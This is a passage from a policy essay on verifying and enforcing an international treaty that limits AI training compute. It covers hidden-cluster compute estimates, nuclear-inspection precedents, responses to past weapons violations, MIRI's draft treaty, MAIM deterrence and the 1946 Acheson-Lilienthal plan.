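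In a year, the hidden cluster could do about a third more operations than the highest published estimate in Epoch AI's database, the main public one. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that this estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest, so the true record may be higher. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and expects 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028, which would take the hidden cluster about 16 years.

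A secret project of this size could therefore roughly match today's largest training runs. It would soon fall behind if everyone else kept building, but not if a treaty stopped them.

The example overstates what the hidden project could do in some ways. It gives the whole year to one training run and leaves no time for the experiments that come before it. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments, not final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 17 times the hidden cluster, though OpenAI also has to serve about a billion users with them. The hidden cluster's 100,000 is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

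Whether a hidden cluster matters also depends on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ in two others. The table applies the same 40 per cent assumption to clusters of different sizes.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
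|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 500 to 750 MW | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 hours | 2 months |

To break the 10²⁷ limit within a few years, a state would need a cluster large enough for satellites to find. But it could break the 10²⁴ limit in a month with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. This is why MIRI's draft would make owners register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

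### Why the search for hidden chips would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into stopping owners from misusing registered chips, making sure that new chips enter the register, and finding hidden chips. They then ask what happens to each task as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

Watching registered chips gets more expensive because more owners could break the rules. It remains possible, though, because inspectors know where the chips are and can switch off the building as a last resort. Tracking new chips also stays manageable as long as a handful of factories make them all. A secret factory would become more practical if violators could use simpler chips, but it would still be bigger and easier to notice than the data centre it supplied.

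Hidden chips are harder to find when they are spread across smaller sites, because each site leaves fainter traces and there are many more places to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary buildings use as much power as the smallest of these data centres.

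All of this assumes the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is hiding, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They admit they did not study concealment closely.

An AI inspectorate might have to search for a smaller target every few years. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink.

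### Research is harder to find than training

Better algorithms reduce the computing power a hidden project needs, so MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training runs. Scher, who works at MIRI, has examined how the research restrictions could be verified. He cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

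Small experiments are not enough, however. Scher reports that many ideas that work well on a small model are useless on a large one, and that some of the most important advances help more at some scales than at others. A secret team could come up with ideas using a few chips, but it would need many more chips to learn which ideas worked. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the code of training runs on registered clusters. A team that tested a new method there would risk exposing it, so it would need a large secret cluster of its own.

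This seems right for a team that wants to build the best model in the world. It is less reassuring if the team only wants to find a cheaper way to build an existing model, because the team could test its methods at a moderate scale and compare the results with published ones.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations |
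| Declared organisations that could do forbidden research | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, registration of research plans, monitoring of chip factories |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, checks on what users ask models to do |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping research-capable models, algorithms and data away from violators |

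Only eight of the 28 target undeclared projects, although Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Most of the eight are ordinary police and intelligence work, which governments could start at once. The precedent for one of them is discouraging, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The IAEA has also almost never used its special inspections.

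The list is also based on the assumption that research needs human researchers. If AI systems take over most of that work, a secret project will need little besides chips.

### Would all these checks be enough?

The optimists' case rests on combining many imperfect checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent "layers":

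- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If six independent layers of detection each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. The 30 per cent is invented, but the example shows why no single layer needs to be perfect.

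The chance of detection is lower for a secret site. Inspectors can't attach a sensor to a chip they haven't found, so detection depends mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each of these three layers had a 30 per cent chance of detecting the site and worked independently, the combined chance would be about 66 per cent. That figure is generous, because a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens all three layers together. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear. They also warn that violators could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

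Sceptics worry that a violator could avoid having a large site by spreading one training run over many small ones. MIRI found this loophole in its draft treaty and tightened the definition of a cluster. It estimates that the change would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many sites. The project would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so MIRI concludes that somebody would almost certainly reveal the project. That is plausible, although a technician who looks after a few servers may have no idea what they are for.

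Domestic chip production is another concern, because a state that makes its own chips does not need a foreign supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, but China is still well behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. The more realistic danger is a known factory under-reporting its output, and inspectors could guard against that only if China let them in.

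Speed may be the sceptics' best argument. Most of the secret nuclear programmes had run for years without producing a bomb when outsiders found them. Suppose an AI project needs two years to build a secret site and one year to train a model. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have only a 27 per cent chance of finding it before training ends. For an even chance, they would need a yearly chance of about 21 per cent.

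### What nuclear inspectors can teach

Baker's study of nuclear verification gives more reason for hope than these numbers. He finds that the strongest inspection systems for American and Russian arsenals and for nuclear tests have as clean a record as the Additional Protocol. None of these systems was strong at first. The IAEA initially inspected only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they agreed to inspect the long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI verification system that governments can quickly expand if they become more worried.

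Baker also answers the objection that governments would never reveal where their data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, which was surely harder. But his optimism applies to training on thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on methods that engineers are still developing to check those chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

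In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. The easiest to copy is a database in which the agency collects news, scientific papers and other public information about each country's nuclear work. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. The closest AI equivalent of counting uranium is a full list of the hardware in each data centre, which Krawec rates as much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

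The IAEA's analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what other sources report. They investigate when these differ, as they did with North Korea in 1992. An AI inspectorate could compare chip sales, hardware lists and electricity use in the same way, but governments would first have to make declarations.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

No inspection system will ever prove that a country has no secret AI project, so governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the same question in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year,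 and the Americans asked for seven.

Each number was a political judgement rather than a scientific calculation. It reflected how much cheating a government would risk and how much spying it would allow. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

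Daley expects a similar fight over AI. If a government fears spying, it will restrict what inspectors can see. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty can use to demand more intrusive inspections, which in turn increase the fear of spying. Opponents of a nuclear test ban were right that a large underground cavity can muffle an explosion, but they assumed that cheating this way would be easy. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and how much a cheat would lose if caught. Likewise, someone will always be able to describe a way to hide some AI chips.

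Daley suggests that the two sides test verification methods together before they negotiate, so that they at least argue from the same facts. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, which is far too long for AI. He also wants checks that work during training. Discovering a finished model, he writes, "provides information, not a warning", because the violator can already copy it.

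Governments could use joint tests to estimate how likely they are to miss a cluster of 100,000 H100s. They would still have to judge whether that risk is acceptable, which depends partly on the alternative. With no treaty in place, OpenAI alone was using about 17 times as many at the end of 2025, so a treaty that might miss 100,000, though imperfect, could still be an improvement.

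## What happens after a violation is found?

Governments have responded to secret weapons programmes with everything from private complaints to invasion, and some responses took years. In January 1961, when experts were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection—What?", that detection alone deters nobody. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage the reaction or live with it. Iklé had covered the same theme a year earlier in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960).

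The injured country can try to restore the balance, for instance by resuming its own tests. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, because a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than before the treaty, and one that isn't caught ends up ahead. To deter cheating, the injured country has to leave the violator worse off, perhaps by starting a large military build-up. Its voters must pay for the build-up and accept the risk of an arms race.

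Iklé expected democracies to find it hard to respond to a violation. The evidence has to convince the public as well as the experts, and a government that values good relations with the violator can treat an ambiguous finding as a misunderstanding. He also thought that people around the world forget violations quickly, and that sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

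His argument fits the condition for cheating given earlier, in which d was the chance that other states detect a programme in time to stop it. That chance is the product of the chance that they find the programme and the chance that they then act effectively. In the starting case, a state cheats if d is below 0.5. Suppose inspectors would find 90 per cent of programmes, but the state thinks other governments would act effectively on only 40 per cent of the findings. Then d is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and the state cheats. If inspectors found every programme, d would rise only to 0.4, and the state would still cheat.

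### How governments responded

| Programme | Exposed | First major response | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological | October 1989 | Private protests, 1990 | Months | Admission in 1992; military sites still closed |
| Iraq | June 1991 | Dismantling under UN inspectors, 1991 | Months | Nuclear programme ended; invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea (plutonium) | Mid-1992 | Agreed Framework, October 1994 | About 2 years | Eight-year freeze |
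| North Korea (uranium) | October 2002 | UN sanctions, October 2006 | 4 years | Nuclear arsenal |
| Libya | October 2003 | Negotiated surrender, December 2003 | 2 months | Programme ended |
| Syria | Early 2007 | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | About 5 months | Reactor never rebuilt |
| Iran | August 2002 | UN sanctions, December 2006 | Over 4 years | Deal in 2015; strikes in 2025 and 2026; uranium unverified |

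The gaps are approximate, and they leave out smaller steps such as talks and warnings.

Iraq had just lost a war and was already under a UN trade embargo when inspectors uncovered its nuclear programme. Inspectors dismantled the enrichment equipment, removed the last of the reactor fuel by early 1994, and oversaw the destruction of much of Iraq's chemical arsenal. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and the rest of its chemical ones without letting inspectors watch, so it could not prove they were gone. The embargo stayed in place, and ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under it.

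In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it was obstructing inspections. Koch, Scheber and Guthe consider the bombing counterproductive (*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, 2018). Inspectors did not return for four years. In 2003 the two countries went to war over Iraq's forbidden weapons, but found that virtually all of them had gone, most soon after the 1991 Gulf War. Iklé had worried about the opposite problem, that governments would do too little about a real violation.

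Libya gave up its programme in return for better relations, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, while others pointed out that Gaddafi had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. North Korea said at the time that the West had tricked Libya into disarming and then attacked it, and other governments offered a similar bargain have reason to remember Libya's case.

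Syria's case shows how ambiguous evidence can divide allies. In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the Americans photographs of a building in Syria. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but they had found no plant for separating plutonium and were much less sure that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. President Bush therefore proposed diplomacy, and Israel bombed the reactor on its own. The Israeli and American governments then said very little about the strike for months, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action.

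In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but feared that North Korea would respond by shelling Seoul. The administration instead negotiated the Agreed Framework, which offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors that were less suited to making bomb material. Roberts (2001) notes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought sanctions had helped to persuade North Korea. The agreement stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years without a war, though critics call it a failure because North Korea cheated by pursuing uranium enrichment.

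When the agreement collapsed, the United States turned to talks with North Korea that also included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In 2005 North Korea again promised to disarm, but a year later it tested a nuclear bomb. Koch and colleagues describe a cycle of North Korean provocations and American concessions that lasted until North Korea abandoned the talks in 2009.

### Iran since 2002

In the first years after Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed, Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran and persuaded it to suspend enrichment for a time. The Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them until 2010. From 2012, American and European measures against Iran's banks and oil sales did much more damage, and Iran accepted the 2015 nuclear deal partly to escape them. But the sanctions did not stop the programme, and Iran enriched more uranium while they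 were in force than it had before.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme in about 2009 and 2010 by destroying around a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months.

After the 2015 deal broke down, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. UN sanctions returned that September at the request of Britain, France and Germany. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit missile sites, air defences and airfields, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

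Iran still says it is firmly committed to resuming its safeguards obligations when conditions permit, and the IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. Neither offer has produced results. In December 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its leader had not authorised talks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Eslami also said that Iran's own expertise would allow it to rebuild the damaged plants.

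### Does force delay a programme or harden it?

The argument over military strikes began with Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb ten years later, when it went to war over Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that the raid turned a hesitant and poorly organised effort into a determined secret one. Both may be right, since the raid destroyed one route to plutonium and Iraq then spent far more on a different route to a bomb, which inspectors did not see.

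Officials disagreed just as widely about how far the June 2025 strikes set Iran back. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated only a few months in a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon later estimated up to two years, and the director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years. Nearly eighteen months later, American and Iranian officials both say enrichment has not resumed. If that is true, the leaked estimate was too low, although fear of another attack may have held Iran back as much as the damage did.

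The strikes on Iran also ended inspections at the bombed sites, so other governments now know much less about its uranium. Force worked best in Syria, where the programme consisted of a single building and depended on foreign help. Iraq and Iran had thousands of their own engineers, who still knew how to do the work after the bombing.

### Why is open withdrawal harder to answer?

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993, before suspending that withdrawal. Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea is still one of them. The Security Council discussed the matter in April 2003 but took no action, largely because China objected. It imposed its first sanctions in 2006, after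 North Korea had tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb.

When a state is caught violating a treaty in secret, other governments can unite behind a clear accusation that it lied. A state that withdraws is using a right in the treaty, so its critics have to argue that it used the right improperly or punish it for something lawful. Inspectors can't help with a withdrawal, because everyone already knows what has happened.

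Critics of a violation also have to persuade states that don't feel threatened by it. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state that leaves the treaty remains responsible for violations it committed beforehand, and encouraged suppliers to demand their equipment back. No withdrawal has yet tested either measure.

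Iranian politicians are debating withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2026 a member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to leave. Supporters thought staying would bring "nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said senior officials had ruled withdrawal out. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating the matter could do further harm (Vetogate, *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, 2026). In November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

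Ardestani's advice is worrying because it is logical. A government that followed it would cheat in secret for as long as possible and leave the treaty once it was too late for anyone to stop it.

### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

Some strategists think states will stop dangerous AI projects by sabotage, with or without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

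Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state rushing towards superintelligence threatens all the others. If it keeps control of the system, it may dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states therefore have a strong motive to disrupt the project. They could start by covertly interfering with training, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If every government expects this response, none should start the rush. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this situation. They recommend making it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building large data centres away from cities.

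Critics reply that under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it would have to attack first, based on evidence about what a rival's model may soon be able to do. Iklé's problem of ambiguous evidence is harder here than it was in 2007, when American officials hesitated even with photographs of a reactor. A state could also respond to the threat by hiding its project or building it underground, as Iran did at Fordow.

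The threat may not be believable against a nuclear power either. In 1963 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. Neither country attacked, even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it tested its first bomb the next year. Today the two countries most likely to lead in AI both have nuclear weapons.

David Abecassis of MIRI has proposed changes to the idea, including an earlier and clearer trigger for a response. Hendrycks and a co-author later replied to critics that deterrence has often worked with unclear thresholds and imperfect intelligence, and that it should encourage rivals to negotiate. Deterrence probably would make a reckless project look riskier. But the threat is least reliable when a government believes it is about to win, because the expected gain is largest and rivals have little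 time to agree on what they are seeing.

### MIRI's enforcement ladder

The treaty drafted at MIRI would use similar threats to enforce an agreed limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would begin with measures such as sanctions and asset freezes. If these failed, the treaty would recognise their right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. *Article XII*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, calls these operations "Protective Actions". They must be necessary, proportionate and based on credible evidence, and can target both members and non-members.

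*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is meant to remove some of the ambiguity that troubled Iklé. If a developer exceeded the training limit without permission, members would assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a government intended. A breach of the limit is much easier to establish than Iran's reasons for enriching uranium, as long as somebody can measure the training run.

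Under the draft treaty, a fifteen-member council would oversee the system. The Security Council's five permanent members would have seats but no veto, and a simple majority could order an inspection of a suspicious site. The draft also gives states less reason to leave, because only members could own or operate the relevant chips. A state that left would be expected to give up its data centres, whereas a state that withdrew from the nuclear treaty could keep its plants. It would probably refuse to give them up, so in practice the rule gives the remaining members grounds to act.

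The legal basis for using force is disputable. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is far from an imminent attack.

MIRI expects leaders to enforce the treaty aggressively because they would have joined it out of fear of extinction. A member of its team calls the result "verification at gunpoint". This may be realistic for a small country facing a united coalition. But if the United States or China broke away, the other would have to threaten a nuclear-armed state. None of the countries in the table that were struck or invaded had nuclear weapons. When Britain and the United States learned about the Soviet biological programme, they complained in private.

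One Cold War case is more encouraging. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of a treaty limiting missile defences. According to Koch and colleagues, two American presidents rejected every Soviet excuse and insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. Of their four cases, only this one ended peacefully, and they think it helped that the treaty had just two parties, since America's allies cared much less about the radar. But the resolution took six years and a new Soviet leader, and the half-built radar posed little danger in the meantime.

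### How much warning would an AI dash give?

The American officials and scientists who planned international control of atomic energy in 1946 counted on a year or more of warning. They expected that a country that seized the nuclear plants on its territory would still need about that long to make bombs, which would give other countries time to respond.

An AI dash could be much faster, because a state that withdrew would already have the chips. Earlier estimates imply that China had very roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table assumes, as before, that a developer gets 40 per cent of each chip's top speed.

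| H100-equivalents seized | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Time to reach 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | 8 years |
| 2 million | 21 minutes | 15 days | 5 months |
| 5 million | 8 minutes | 6 days | 2 months |

These training times are probably too short, since no country keeps all its chips in one place and linking distant sites slows training. Still, a state with 2 million chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations before inspectors reached the airport. Under the draft, inspectors need only be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours.

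Passing the limit would not be dangerous in itself, because the largest models of 2026 already used several hundred times as much computing power. It matters more how long a state would need to build something much more capable than the models everyone already has. If that took ten times the computing power of today's largest known training run, or about 10²⁸ operations, 2 million chips would need about five months. The state would also need time to prepare, test the model and put it to use. About five months also passed between the first photographs of Syria's reactor and the air strike, the fastest use of force in the record.

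Better methods would shorten the dash. If the state's researchers got the same result with a third of the computing power, five months would become seven weeks. Amodei claims that AI systems have sped up AI research, which suggests that such gains may come faster than they used to. The state could also start from an existing model instead of training a new one. As with partly enriched uranium, much of the work is already done. MIRI's draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, but a state that had left the treaty could ignore it.

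Other governments would at least know when an open dash began, because the state would expel the inspectors or cut off their monitoring equipment. They could use five months well if they had already agreed how to respond. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and decide on responses before they sign a treaty, and avoid threats they aren't prepared to carry out. Agreeing on responses in advance may be essential for AI, since the Security Council took more than four years to impose sanctions on Iran. A covert dash would give less warning or none, depending on when somebody noticed it.

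### Copied models

A finished AI model is a file, so a state can copy it, which Iran cannot do with any uranium that may have survived the bombing of its nuclear sites. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes up roughly one or two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once a state has copied the file to a few safe places, bombing the data centre that produced the model does not destroy it.

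Sabotage during training has a related weakness, because developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model so that they can resume after a fault. Meta's Llama 3 run recovered from more than 400 interruptions this way. An attack that only stops a training run may delay the project by a few hours. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to destroy the chips or cut off their power for months.

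The chips would still matter after training. A state might run one copy of a large model on one or a few servers, but it would need a data centre to run the many thousands of copies that could speed up its research or plan its military operations. Other countries could limit what the state did with a forbidden model by destroying its chips or blockading the supply of new ones. They would have to keep doing so for as long as the model file existed, and the state might need fewer chips each year to run it. They would also have to worry about thieves and the state's allies, since anyone who obtained a copy could run it somewhere else.

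## Why did the 1946 atomic plan combine control with research?

The Americans who designed a plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 wanted a single organisation to both police and develop the technology. They thought an organisation that only policed it would fall behind the science and fail to attract good scientists, so it would miss the cheating it was supposed to catch. Some proposals for a joint AI laboratory borrow from this plan, so it matters which arguments the designers made and which ones later readers added.

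In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an atomic policy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting. The other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The consultants started with very different views, and first tried to find a way to make inspection work. After more than seven weeks of nearly full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

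### Why inspectors alone would fail

Under the obvious treaty, countries could have built nuclear plants for peaceful purposes if they promised not to make bombs. Inspectors would have had to watch every stage from the mine onwards, because making reactor fuel and making bombs involve many of the same steps. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one enrichment plant of a type then running at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have had to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

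The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was political. If every country runs its own plants, each has the means to cheat and knows that its rivals do too. The consultants expected this suspicion to push countries into secret work, much as claims about American cheating later helped win support for the Soviet biological programme. They concluded that inspection could not provide security while national governments ran the dangerous plants. They still considered inspection vital, but wanted inspectors to have far less to inspect.

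### A warning that needs no interpretation

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material in quantity, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive materials in medicine, running small research reactors, and eventually building power reactors with fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

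This arrangement would make violations much easier to recognise. When countries may mine uranium for power stations, an inspector who finds a mine still has to learn where the ore goes. Under the plan, only the authority could mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". An enrichment plant outside the authority's control would also be a violation, so Iran's secret plant at Natanz would have been one from the start.

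Someone still had to notice the warning signs. The consultants thought rich uranium deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so the authority's surveyors would know where to look. They also thought a secret effort covering every step from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to grant access.

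The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was too confident about how large an effort a secret weapons programme would need, as Iraq's secret enrichment programme later showed, although Iraq faced a much weaker system than the one the report proposed.

### Why the guardians had to do research

Inspectors can't search intelligently for a kind of factory they have never heard of. In 1946 the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a vast amount of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but warned that no law of nature required it, and that the people guarding against atomic war must be the first to know if it changed. Later events have supported this part of the argument best, because modern centrifuge plants need so little power that inspectors who knew only how to look for another Oak Ridge would have missed them.

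The authority would also have to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work, so the consultants wanted it to study atomic explosives itself and be the first to learn if some other material could be used in a bomb. This research would add to the world's knowledge of bombs, but they thought ignorance was more dangerous.

The consultants also hoped that research would make inspection less hostile. The authority's engineers would visit national reactors to give technical advice, and would learn more than inspectors who came only to look for cheating. Because the authority would design its own plants, it could choose processes and layouts that were easy to audit. The consultants gave less thought to whether an organisation proud of its reactors might play down the risks of building more.

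### What the talent claim needs to be true

Recruitment was another reason for combining the two jobs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared a purely policing body to the "prohibition squads" that had hunted for illegal alcohol in the United States. It argued that a body that only policed or suppressed "would neither attract nor hold" the scientists it needed, because the work would be dreary. It expected a growing field with useful products to attract able people, as the airlines had.

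Not all of the other arguments depend on the claim about talent. For example, an unauthorised mine is a clear violation even if the authority's scientists are mediocre. But the authority needs good scientists to stay at the frontier of research, so that part of the plan fails if the claim is false.

For the claim to be true, the authority's work has to be interesting, its pay and working conditions have to compete with those of universities and companies, and governments have to let good people leave. The authority must also find enough able people while recruiting from many countries, since the consultants wanted it to give much weight to nationality. They called good recruitment a reasonable hope and were confident only that the authority would recruit better than a police force, which seems plausible.

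Hiring enough experts to leave rivals without any would be much harder than hiring enough to staff the authority well. As an invented example, suppose a country has 1,000 people with the relevant skills, and a bomb project needs 200 of them. If the authority hires the best 300, it is very well staffed, but 700 people remain. To stop the project by recruitment alone, it would have to hire more than 800 and keep hiring as universities trained replacements. Even that would work only if the project couldn't manage with less talented people.

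The consultants never made the bigger claim, and much of their plan would have worked against it. They wanted the authority to give "vigorous encouragement" to national and private research, and they thought it unwise to exclude outside experts even from the dangerous work. The authority's plants would have trained skilled staff in many countries, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* looks forward to a time when there are no secrets about atomic energy. The authority's scientists were supposed to notice what other scientists were doing, which is easier when there are many of them and they talk openly about their work.

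Employing experts does not guarantee their loyalty either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb as part of the British team, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

### Spreading the plants

The authority could not have defended its plants against the country where they stood. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed that the authority's charter maintain a "strategic balance" by distributing plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the consultants expected that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. To lengthen that delay, the authority would keep its stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for weapons.

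The balance would have reassured the major powers most. A small country without a plant would have had to rely on others to respond. If the authority had collapsed, several countries would also have been left with plants that could make bomb material, including some that might never have built their own. The consultants accepted this because they thought that otherwise every capable country would build such plants in secret.

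They also proposed keeping the existing American plants in the United States throughout the transition, so that the country would be in a favourable position if the plan failed at any point. American officials needed that reassurance, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the plan.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, but in his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the authority they had proposed and its research role. He said the authority must be "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge and proposed giving it the sole right to study atomic explosives.

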